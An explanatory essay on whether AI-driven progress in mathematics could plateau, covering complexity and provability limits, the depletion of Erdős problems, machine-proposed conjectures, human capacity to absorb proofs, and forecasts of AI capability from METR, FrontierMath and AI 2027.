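A proof that P = NP would transform mathematics only if it led to a practical method. A method that took n² steps to find a proof of n symbols would find a million-symbol proof in a trillion steps, which is trivial for a modern chip. One that took n^100 steps would need 10^600 steps for the same proof. A proof that P ≠ NP would establish that no method finds every short proof quickly, but not that any particular theorem is hard to prove, or that hard cases are common. Neither result would help with statements that have no proof, or only a very long one.

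A result from October illustrates the difference between theory and practice. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that needs fewer steps. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Lean confirmed a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's bound that still refutes the hypothesis. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long publicly doubted the hypothesis, said he felt vindicated.

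As far as the proofs show, the new algorithms do not speed up any puzzle small enough to write down. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, worked out the constants that OpenAI's paper left out. For puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, the proven running time beats trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, found that Anthropic's method, and a broad class of variations on it, cannot give any speedup below about 2^6000 switches.

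The theory of hard problems also survived nearly intact. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed that a weaker assumption from 1990 can replace the refuted one in most of its uses. The older assumption rules out algorithms that solve 3-SAT in about 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power of n below 1 in the exponent. October's algorithms are consistent with it because they are slower than that. But the older assumption is also unproved, and hundreds of studies had relied on the one that was just refuted.

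Physics also limits brute force. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. Today's chips use roughly a trillionth of a joule per arithmetic operation, hundreds of millions of times as much, although each operation erases many bits. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year would supply enough energy for about 10^45 erasures. At one erasure per candidate, that is enough for a blind search for 45 ideas with b = 10, or about 95 with b = 3. Reversible computers could in principle avoid Landauer's minimum, and quantum computers could cut a blind search to about the square root of its size, which doubles the number of ideas within reach. But Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, fewer than it would take to try every combination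 of 400 yes-or-no choices.

### Do the theorems reach problems people care about?

None of these results gives human mathematicians an advantage over machines. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that Gödel's theorem does, because a person can see that a system's unprovable Gödel sentence is true. The usual reply is that the person knows this only by assuming that the axioms are consistent, and a machine can assume that too.

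The theorems also concern worst cases. Chip designers routinely solve satisfiability puzzles with millions of variables, although the general problem is NP-complete, because their puzzles have structure that software can exploit. The theorem about proof lengths guarantees that some short statements have only extremely long proofs, but many of the statements logicians use to show this are artificial, and nobody would otherwise want to prove them.

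Some natural questions, however, cannot be answered from the usual axioms. Georg Cantor conjectured in 1878 that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute this conjecture, known as the continuum hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a fairly natural statement about colouring finite sets that is true but unprovable from the standard axioms for whole numbers, although stronger axioms prove it easily.

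For some other natural statements, the only known proofs are very long. In 2016 three computer scientists showed that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Their computer-generated proof took up about 200 terabytes. A shorter proof may exist, but the example shows that a short question can require a great deal of computing.

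The Busy Beaver numbers show how quickly such difficulty can arise. The nth is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, can take before stopping if it has n internal states, uses two symbols and starts on a blank tape. The first five are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and an online collaboration proved the fifth in 2024. The sixth exceeds a tower of ten million 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Deciding whether at least one six-state machine stops is a problem much like the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and, for odd ones, tripling and adding 1. In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a machine with 745 states that stops only if ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever, so it cannot determine the 745th Busy Beaver number.

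These examples make it plausible that some famous open problems have no proof, but nobody has shown this for P versus NP or any other open Millennium problem. The evidence so far leans against unprovability. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, and most known unprovable statements come from set theory or the study of extremely fast-growing functions.

The record of proofs is also biased because it includes only provable statements. As AI systems work through a fixed list of open problems, any unprovable ones make up a growing share of what remains. Sometimes a mathematician can show that a problem is unprovable, as Cohen did, and that counts as an answer. But no program can do this in every case, so a lab whose search keeps failing may have no way to tell whether ten times the budget would help.

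How a problem looks on paper doesn't show whether it can be solved, either. In 2020, Aaronson described a 744-state Turing machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Alpöge and Claude have since shown that it runs forever. Riebel's machine has 745 states, and ZFC cannot prove that it runs forever unless ZFC is inconsistent.

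## Could good problems or human attention run out first?

Logic guarantees an endless supply of hard statements, but most of them are not worth anyone's time. People could still run out of questions they want answered, or of time to understand the answers. More computing power would not directly fix either shortage.

### One step or a steady climb

Davies compares solving the stock of famous problems to AI replacing every lawyer by 2030. AI could not replace them all again in 2031, so the gain would happen only once. After the famous problems were solved, progress in mathematics would depend on people finding new questions, which Davies calls the most difficult thing in the field.

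Davies's argument depends on how many new problems each solution raises. Suppose mathematicians start with 1,000 problems they care about, and each solution raises m more on average. If m is 0, AI solves 1,000 problems and stops. If m is 0.5, the total is 2,000, if m is 0.9, it is 10,000, and if m is 1 or more, the supply never runs out. If people also add 100 problems a year from other sources, AI solves 100/(1 − m) a year in the long run, or 1,000 a year when m is 0.9. Davies's conclusion holds when m is close to 0, but nobody has measured m.

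Paul Erdős's problems are the best-documented stock of good problems, and AI is using it up. Erdős died in 1996, so the list that Thomas Bloom keeps online can grow only as people find old questions in Erdős's papers. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems changed status from open to solved, or between five and six a month, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 645 of 1,221 problems still open on 17 October 2026, and 96 newly resolved from March to September, or about 14 a month. At that rate the open problems would run out in just under four years, though the monthly figure fell from 33 in April to 3 in June.

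The true pace is probably faster. Willems shows no new solutions in the first half of October, yet according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's 6 October release solved many of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom had picked those problems because they were interesting and difficult, and GPT-6 Astra had solved only 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem. The most likely reason Willems shows no new solutions is that people had not yet checked them and updated the list.

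### Do solutions breed questions?

The usual reply to Davies is that m is large, because good answers raise new questions. For example, soon after the unit distance disproof appeared, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture says that a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. The version for whole numbers is still open.

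In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), Matt Baker, a mathematician who has used AI to prove new theorems, mentions dozens of problems in private notebooks that public models could not solve in September. He expects to invent harder ones easily once those are solved. He also cites Gödel, but that argument is weak, since Gödel's theorem guarantees that unprovable statements exist, not that they are interesting.

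Terence Tao worries that AI may itself lower m. Mathematicians pose many problems for what people learn by working on them, and an AI that solves one early cuts that work short. Tao describes good open problems as "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mint reports that in September a young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about gaps between prime numbers, and within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Tao was relieved that Stadlmann had published first.

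People could also supply fewer questions. Tao points out that mathematicians have a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves if a rumour is enough to set thousands of agents to work on a problem. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that there was no longer any point in trying.

So m probably depends on how quickly people can understand a solution. People took weeks to understand the unit distance disproof and may take far longer to understand the Riemann proof.

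### Machines that propose conjectures

AI could also supply the questions. In 2021 a machine-learning model found an unexpected correlation between two ways of describing knots, but people had to turn it into a theorem and prove it (Moradifam 2026, *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*). Newer systems do more of the work themselves.

One of these is *PatternMiner* (2026). A language model picks a narrow task related to a research question, generates examples with mathematical software and trains a small model on them. The language model then studies how the small model solves the task, turns what it finds into a conjecture and searches for counterexamples. In five studies, mostly in algebraic combinatorics, the system formulated and proved conjectures related to four of the problems. One result settled two of other researchers' published conjectures. The agents often changed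 the question along the way or narrowed it to an easier case, as people do.

Producing conjectures in bulk is easier still. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) cites 2025 work by Onda and colleagues, who generated Lean conjectures on a large scale and screened out badly formed and trivial ones. This screening does not test whether a conjecture matters. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), which presents a conjecture-mining agent called HypothesiX, acknowledges that judging novelty and significance often still takes a person.

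### Can a program learn taste?

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) measures mathematical taste by looking at which theorems in Mathlib people had singled out. Contributors had marked 3,205 as the main results of their files, 1,684 had names such as "Fermat's little theorem", and others appeared on curated lists such as a well-known list of 100 theorems.

Gangloff then tried to predict these choices from properties that a program can compute once a theorem has a proof. These include the lengths of the statement and proof, the depth of the chain of earlier results the theorem depends on, and the spread of subfields it draws on. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a singled-out theorem above another from the same subfield, so guessing would score 50%.

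| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much later theorems use it | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Proof length relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| All properties known at the time of proof | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model reading the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Those properties and the language model together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

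Taste was also largely shared. A single set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power of weights fitted to each group's choices. Subfields had no detectable taste of their own, while individual paper authors had a small but stable one. This counts against the idea that taste is too personal for a machine to learn. The language model in the table dates from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

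These scores are still too low to remove the need for readers. Suppose a system produces a million statements, 1,000 of them interesting, and each group's scores follow a bell curve. If the best method for main results keeps the top 1%, it keeps 10,000 statements, about 140 of them interesting. A reader would go through about 70 statements to find each one, and the filter would have discarded the other 860 interesting statements.

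The test is also easier than finding interesting statements among those a machine invents. People chose every theorem in Mathlib as worth writing down, so the method only separates the main results of human mathematics from the supporting ones. A machine could invent statements that score well because their proofs are long and draw on many subfields, but that interest no one. Davies fears that AI will build meaningless structures like these and nobody will be able to tell.

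### Can recombination produce a new kind of object?

Good taste helps only if some of the candidates are worth choosing. In an August position paper, *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) doubts that today's systems can produce one kind of candidate at all, however much computing they have.

On this account, language models recombine moves they have learned. They are good at finding a new example of a known kind of thing, such as a set or a counterexample, because the problem specifies what to look for, but they cannot invent a new kind. Niels Abel had shown by 1824 that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Some of these equations can be solved that way, but no list of examples would have explained which. Évariste Galois answered the question by attaching to each equation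 a group of permutations of its solutions, and so created group theory. Similarly, Alan Turing had to see that mathematics could describe a clerk following written rules before there was any space of machines to search.

If Gangloff is right, this is a boundary in the strict sense, because more computing would only allow a more thorough search of the known kinds. An experiment by Pal and colleagues, described in DeBardeleben's *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), fits this idea. Their system built a growing network of concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the system kept adding concepts, but they no longer took it further from its starting point. This was only one system, and a better model might have gone further.

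Gangloff also gives the opposing view, that recombination only needs more scale. More computing, better software around the model or repeated training on the model's own successful proofs might still reach the new kinds of concept. Gangloff replies that scaled-up search alone has not done this in any known case, but calls the claim that recombination is not enough a bet. It would be lost if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved valuable.

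Gangloff's argument seems weakest where it moves from particular systems to language models in general. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two of its main examples, search for a fixed kind of object because their users specify one. A language model working in Lean can write any definition, and Gangloff concedes that every new definition consists of existing parts. New kinds of object are therefore possible but improbable, and better training or more attempts could make them less so. Gangloff also points out that nearly all the headline results from systems that chose their own searches were constructions or counterexamples. The Riemann proof weakens that evidence only a little, since people had set the target and Alpöge steered the work.

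Gangloff's paper suggests a way to settle the matter. A counterexample is usually long and tied to one problem, while a new concept is usually short and makes other results possible. Bessis gives an example from human mathematics. Once he had the right definitions, a theorem in one of his preprints took only a few pages to prove, and one of those definitions later became the key ingredient in his solution of a classical problem. Other mathematicians adopted the language in a 700-page book.

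The same test would work on AI systems. Researchers could collect the definitions that the systems wrote without a human suggestion in this year's proofs, and count how many later proofs of unrelated problems use each one. If a few short definitions came into wide use, that would refute Gangloff. If none did over several years while computing kept growing, the bet would look much stronger. The first to check is the tensor framework behind several of November's complexity results, if the models rather than their users devised it.

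Jacob Tsimerman predicted in his Fields Medal lecture in July that AI would propose conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years, according to Plus Magazine (2026).

### What it costs to understand a proof

Every accepted result also takes human time after the proof is found. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides the work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory that textbooks teach. AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the rest, so Tao expects "proof indigestion" throughout the process.

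OpenAI's system needed about three hours for each of its 372 result families in October. An expert spending a 40-hour week refereeing each one would need about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years. Lean removes part of that work for results with formal proofs, but a referee still has to judge whether the result is new, whether it credits earlier work and whether others can use its ideas.

Volunteers do most of this work, and the material they receive is getting longer. Bloom described to Quanta Magazine papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI had written and checked, and that no person had read or ever would.

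AI can help with the write-up, but Tao thinks it tends to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ones, and that even a well-polished version can make every step look equally easy. Human authors leave signs of difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down.

The last stage is the slowest and, in Tao's view, the most valuable. Mathematicians restate a result in its most natural general form, replace the first proof with a better one, and connect the result to related work. Tao judges success by the standard in William Thurston's 1994 essay, "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". He would consider a computer-verified proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it.

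Some results take almost no human attention to absorb. The degree–diameter problem asks how large a network can be when each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a limited number of steps of each other. Its public table has 126 entries, and DeBardeleben counts 192 new records across 80 of those entries in 2026, up to 7 October. A program can check each network exactly, and people who look up the table just find a larger number.

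### A limit for people or for mathematics?

DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, thinks progress is now limited by the work of formalising results, independently reviewing and correcting them, and assimilating them into the mathematical record. DeBardeleben considers the objection that capable agents should reduce this work too, since it all involves reasoning, and answers that a limit remains wherever a task needs something reasoning cannot supply, such as a physical measurement or an institution that can take responsibility. Pure mathematics needs no measurements, so most of its backlog could shrink as agents get better at reviewing and explaining, but agents cannot understand the results on people's behalf.

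How much that matters depends on what mathematics is for. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the Navier–Stokes result, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind welcomes machine-made truths as valuable even if people cannot understand them. Davies agrees only where someone can verify that the mathematics has a real-world use, and calls the rest "burning compute for no reason". *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the question of what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read, which neither Nguyen nor Davies answers.

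Mathematicians have lived with milder versions of this. Moradifam points to the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians accept and use although nobody is expected to keep either proof in their head.

Even on Thurston's standard, scarce attention slows progress without stopping it. If 1,000 people can each absorb ten results a year, they absorb 10,000 a year however many the machines produce, and the total keeps rising. Better explanations would let them absorb more. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) argues hopefully that abstraction will let people keep up, as it already lets undergraduates learn quantum mechanics, even if people may not follow every step of a proof. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and is one of the most active contributors to Bloom's site, rewrites language models' proofs by hand to make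 them simpler, more general and easier to read.

But the number of people able to do this could fall. One mathematician quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* expects that people will still be able to digest the machines' proofs, but fears that AI will destroy the social structures that support the work. Baker worries similarly about graduate students, who learn by struggling with problems that a model can now solve for them.

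A shortage of human attention could also hold back AI systems. Tao notes that these systems owe their success to training on theories that generations of mathematicians have tidied and rebuilt. If the tidying falls far behind, future models will learn from a longer and less organised literature. Checking proofs in Lean protects them from learning false ones, and so from the contamination trap in the NOVA model, but it doesn't make a true proof instructive. Agents might take over the tidying, though according to Tao they rarely find the rearrangements that would make their own proofs readable.

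## How have predictions of a plateau fared, and what do forecasts say now?

It is too early to know whether mathematics will run short of good problems or of readers, but several older predictions of a plateau in AI can already be checked. Most were right about what was about to slow down but wrong to assume that progress depended on it.

### The wall of 2022

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that larger neural networks would not become reliable reasoners. He argued that engineers would have to combine them with symbolic software, which follows exact rules. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4. Lee reports that, by METR's measure, GPT-4 could complete programming tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, up from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5. It also scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, according to Skuse's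 *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*.

The argument resumed in November 2024, after news reports that OpenAI and its rivals were gaining less from each larger pretraining run. Disappointment with GPT-4.5 a few months later fitted those reports. But by then o1 had shown that reinforcement learning and longer thinking could also raise performance. It scored 94.8% on MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best models had scored 5% in 2021.

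In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus says his 2022 essay was only about pure scaling, and credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools such as code interpreters and verifiers. Mathematics fits this account fairly well, since Lean is a symbolic program and h1 solved far fewer Putnam problems without its search and testing tools. But newer language models did better than older ones in the same harness. Marcus was right that scaling alone would disappoint, though about three years early. Anyone who took the 2022 essay's title to mean that AI would stop improving was wrong.

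### A warning about reasoning models

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI warned in *How far can reasoning models scale* that progress in reasoning models might slow within about a year. OpenAI had used ten times as much computing on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and had released o3 only four months later. DeepSeek-R1, an open model about as good as o1, had used roughly 6 × 10^23 operations for reinforcement learning, while the largest training runs used more than 10^26 in total. If reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close a gap of that size in 7 to 11 months. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

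The article added that progress might continue anyway if most of the gains had come from better data or algorithms. TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) reported more bluntly that rapid gains were "nearing practical and economic ceilings".

The part about computing seems to have come true. By Toby Ord's estimate, xAI was already spending about as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining when it released Grok 4 that July. But progress did not slow. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic dates from October 2025 and did not come from faster growth in training compute. It was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

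But companies can buy more than training compute. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, Anthropic has paid for much of its extra speed, and larger budgets may so far have hidden diminishing returns.

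Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecast that the fast recent growth in the length of tasks AI can complete would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. As of November there was no clear sign of a slowdown, but the forecast period runs through 2027.

### Seventy per cent of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of more than 300 original mathematics problems, ranging from undergraduate to early postdoctoral level. Each has a known answer that a program can check. The problems are divided into four tiers, with the fourth the hardest. In October 2025, no model had scored above 29% on the first three tiers in a single run, and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI asked how many of those problems existing models could solve with enough attempts.

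In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Burnham ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 private FrontierMath problems. The share solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32, but the first doubling of attempts added 5.4 percentage points and the last only 1.5. Extending that pattern put GPT-5's limit below 50%. Across all of Epoch AI's runs, which included several models, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Burnham allowed another 7 points for unlimited repeats of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 more for the other models, which brought the estimated limit to 70%.

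By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on FrontierMath's first three tiers and 88% on the fourth, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Opus 4.5, an earlier model from the same company, scored below 10% on the fourth tier at the start of the year.

Burnham had assumed that at most 10% of the problems contained errors, which was far too low. Epoch AI audited the benchmark, corrected 135 problems and removed twelve, and scores rose across the board (Digital Applied, 2026). Some problems that looked out of reach probably had wrong official answers.

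The estimate covered only the models of October 2025, though, and nothing since has shown that those models could have solved many more problems. The same article projected that newer models would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, and they did, with some help from the corrected answers. As with AlphaProof Nexus, a better model solved problems that a weaker one had failed to solve in repeated attempts.

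Burnham also tested ten unsolved problems with 100 more GPT-5 attempts on each, and all 1,000 attempts failed. This rules out a large stock of problems that GPT-5 would soon have solved with more attempts, but it cannot distinguish very hard problems from impossible ones. Burnham gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time, so one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. If all ten problems had been like that, there would still have been about a 38% chance that all 1,000 extra attempts failed.

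Forecasts made a few months later underestimated the pace of progress. In spring 2026 the best score was 50%, and Skuse reported that the benchmark's makers expected models to reach its ceiling in the next year or two. Skuse thought it not unrealistic that GPT-10 or Gemini 8 would produce significant breakthroughs in mathematics. OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May and produced its Navier–Stokes solution in September, when it had only just reached GPT-6.

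### What a mathematician saw in January

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, took a position between strong scepticism and enthusiasm. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* (29 January 2026, transcript in *Epoch After Hours*), Litt described asking models for ideas whenever he thought about an open problem. He said their ideas were "almost always sort of nonsense" and that none had looked promising for a deep problem.

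The unit distance disproof appeared less than four months later. Litt's observation about the models was probably accurate, but the ideas a mathematician gets from a public model were a poor guide to what an unreleased model could find when told to keep working. Unlike Litt, Gowers could examine a finished proof and some of the model's reasoning when he bet against a plateau in May.

Litt's other expectations have done better. He thought the main effect of AI would be to make trying an idea very cheap, and in October OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The models are also still "jagged", meaning strong at some tasks and weak at similar-looking others. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's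 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That weakness could matter a great deal for choosing research problems, but much less for proving a theorem already stated in Lean.

### Forecasts that missed on both sides

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best-known forecast of rapid progress, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised their estimate to about 75%.

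The group's later forecasts moved in both directions. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* covers the first revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) covers the second, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covers the last two.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
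| April 2025 | Fully autonomous programming | 2027, as the likeliest year |
| Around January 2026 | Fully autonomous programming | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its software engineers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | Probably 2027 |

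The rows use different milestones and are not strictly comparable, but the forecast still moved by several years in both directions within 19 months. Part of the movement came from judgment. In April, Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, so he cut his estimate of the task length required for full automation of coding from three years of human work to one. With task lengths doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

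The November revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from the report that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, forecasting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

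Naam argues that even the slower forecasts greatly overestimate AI progress on everyday work. In data from inside AI companies, models complete 80% of tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after Naam's own adjustment for vague or impossible requests. Forecasts from benchmark trends give task lengths 33 to 41 times longer, and the original *AI 2027* scenario more than 100 times longer. Epoch AI reached a similar verdict in November, when none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of employees on real tasks from its own work.

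Proving a stated theorem resembles a benchmark task more than an office task, because the goal is exact and Lean can check the proof. Benchmark trends are therefore probably less misleading for mathematics than Naam's comparison suggests.

### From timed tasks to a trend

Most of these forecasts begin with METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success. With t as the human time for a task, the curve has the form

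chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where h is the time horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly 50%. If s = 1 and h = 16 hours, a 4-hour task succeeds 80% of the time and a 64-hour task 20%. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, fits that example well. Marcus gives 16 hours as the longest horizon at 50% success, and Naam gives Mythos Preview 4 hours at 80%.

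A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third, so more attempts could help only with the remaining third.

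The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where equal steps are doublings, and draw a straight line through the points. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record, and at 130.8 days for models since 2023. If the horizon is 16 hours in spring 2026 and the trend continues, it would reach 2,000 hours, about one working year, in late 2028 at the faster rate and at the start of 2030 at the slower one.

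Critics dispute almost every step of METR's method. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to unrealistic tasks and to a small, biased sample of human testers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the calculation with the uncertainty in the human timings included. A consistent error in those timings as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the results.

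The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere, so the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, leading models went from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, then to about 12 hours by February 2026, covering a harder part of the scale in less time. On that reading, underlying ability improved faster in the second period, although the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain.

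### Why early points cannot fix a ceiling

METR assumes exponential growth, a straight line on this scale, because it fit models up to March 2025 much better than growth by a constant amount or a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Others draw a curve that bends upwards. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this disagreement a huge weakness of forecasts based on time horizons, because the choice of curve can change the predicted date enormously.

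The data are also not enough to determine whether there is a ceiling, as the simplest S-shaped curve shows. Its growth rate is r × (1 − y/K), where r is the initial rate, y the present level and K the ceiling, so at 10% of the ceiling, for example, growth is 10% slower than the initial rate. The table assumes a present horizon of 12 hours and an initial doubling time of 131 days.

| Ceiling | Growth rate lost so far | Doubling time now |
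|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 131 days |
| 600 hours | 2% | 133 days |
| 240 hours | 5% | 138 days |
| 120 hours | 10% | 145 days |

METR's uncertainty range for the doubling time extends down to 107 days, 24 days below the central estimate. Even a ceiling of 120 hours, or three working weeks, would lengthen the doubling time by only 14 days. Forecasters estimate a ceiling from such data by dividing 12 hours by the measured slowdown, so an error of a few days in the doubling time moves the estimate by hundreds of hours. If the data show a slight speed-up, this method gives no ceiling.

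*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, so a graph with scores on the vertical axis cannot show whether progress is accelerating or stalling. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and further increases would matter less.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

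Epoch AI expects the main trends in computing to continue through 2030, although shortages of money or chips, or long construction times, could slow them sooner. No forecaster seems to think a stop in the next year is likely unless governments or companies choose one.

Capability forecasts vary widely. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all the contributors to the November AI Futures update expect AI systems good enough to replace human research teams in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

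These methods are less independent than they look, because the METR report influenced the forecasts more than any other evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher is March 2028.

Larger groups of experts have given much later dates. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would outperform people at every task. That milestone is harder than the AI Futures one because it includes physical work, and the survey is old. Prediction markets are more current but often cover narrower questions. Traders on *What will be the METR time horizon* bet on the doubling time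 during 2026. One trader pointed out that the result depends heavily on the highest measurement from 2025, so a single noisy point can decide the bet.

Mathematics has few dated, probabilistic forecasts, and those that exist were soon out of date. Epoch AI's projection of 70% on FrontierMath was about right, but the estimate that models would need another year or two to exhaust the benchmark looks too long. An AI that could replace human AI researchers would presumably help mathematics as well, but the AI Futures forecasts don't estimate how much.

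### The cost nobody forecasts

None of these forecasts estimates the cost of the next important theorem. Time horizons leave out price, benchmark scores come from problems whose answers are already known, and computing forecasts predict how much computing power will be available but not what mathematics it will produce.

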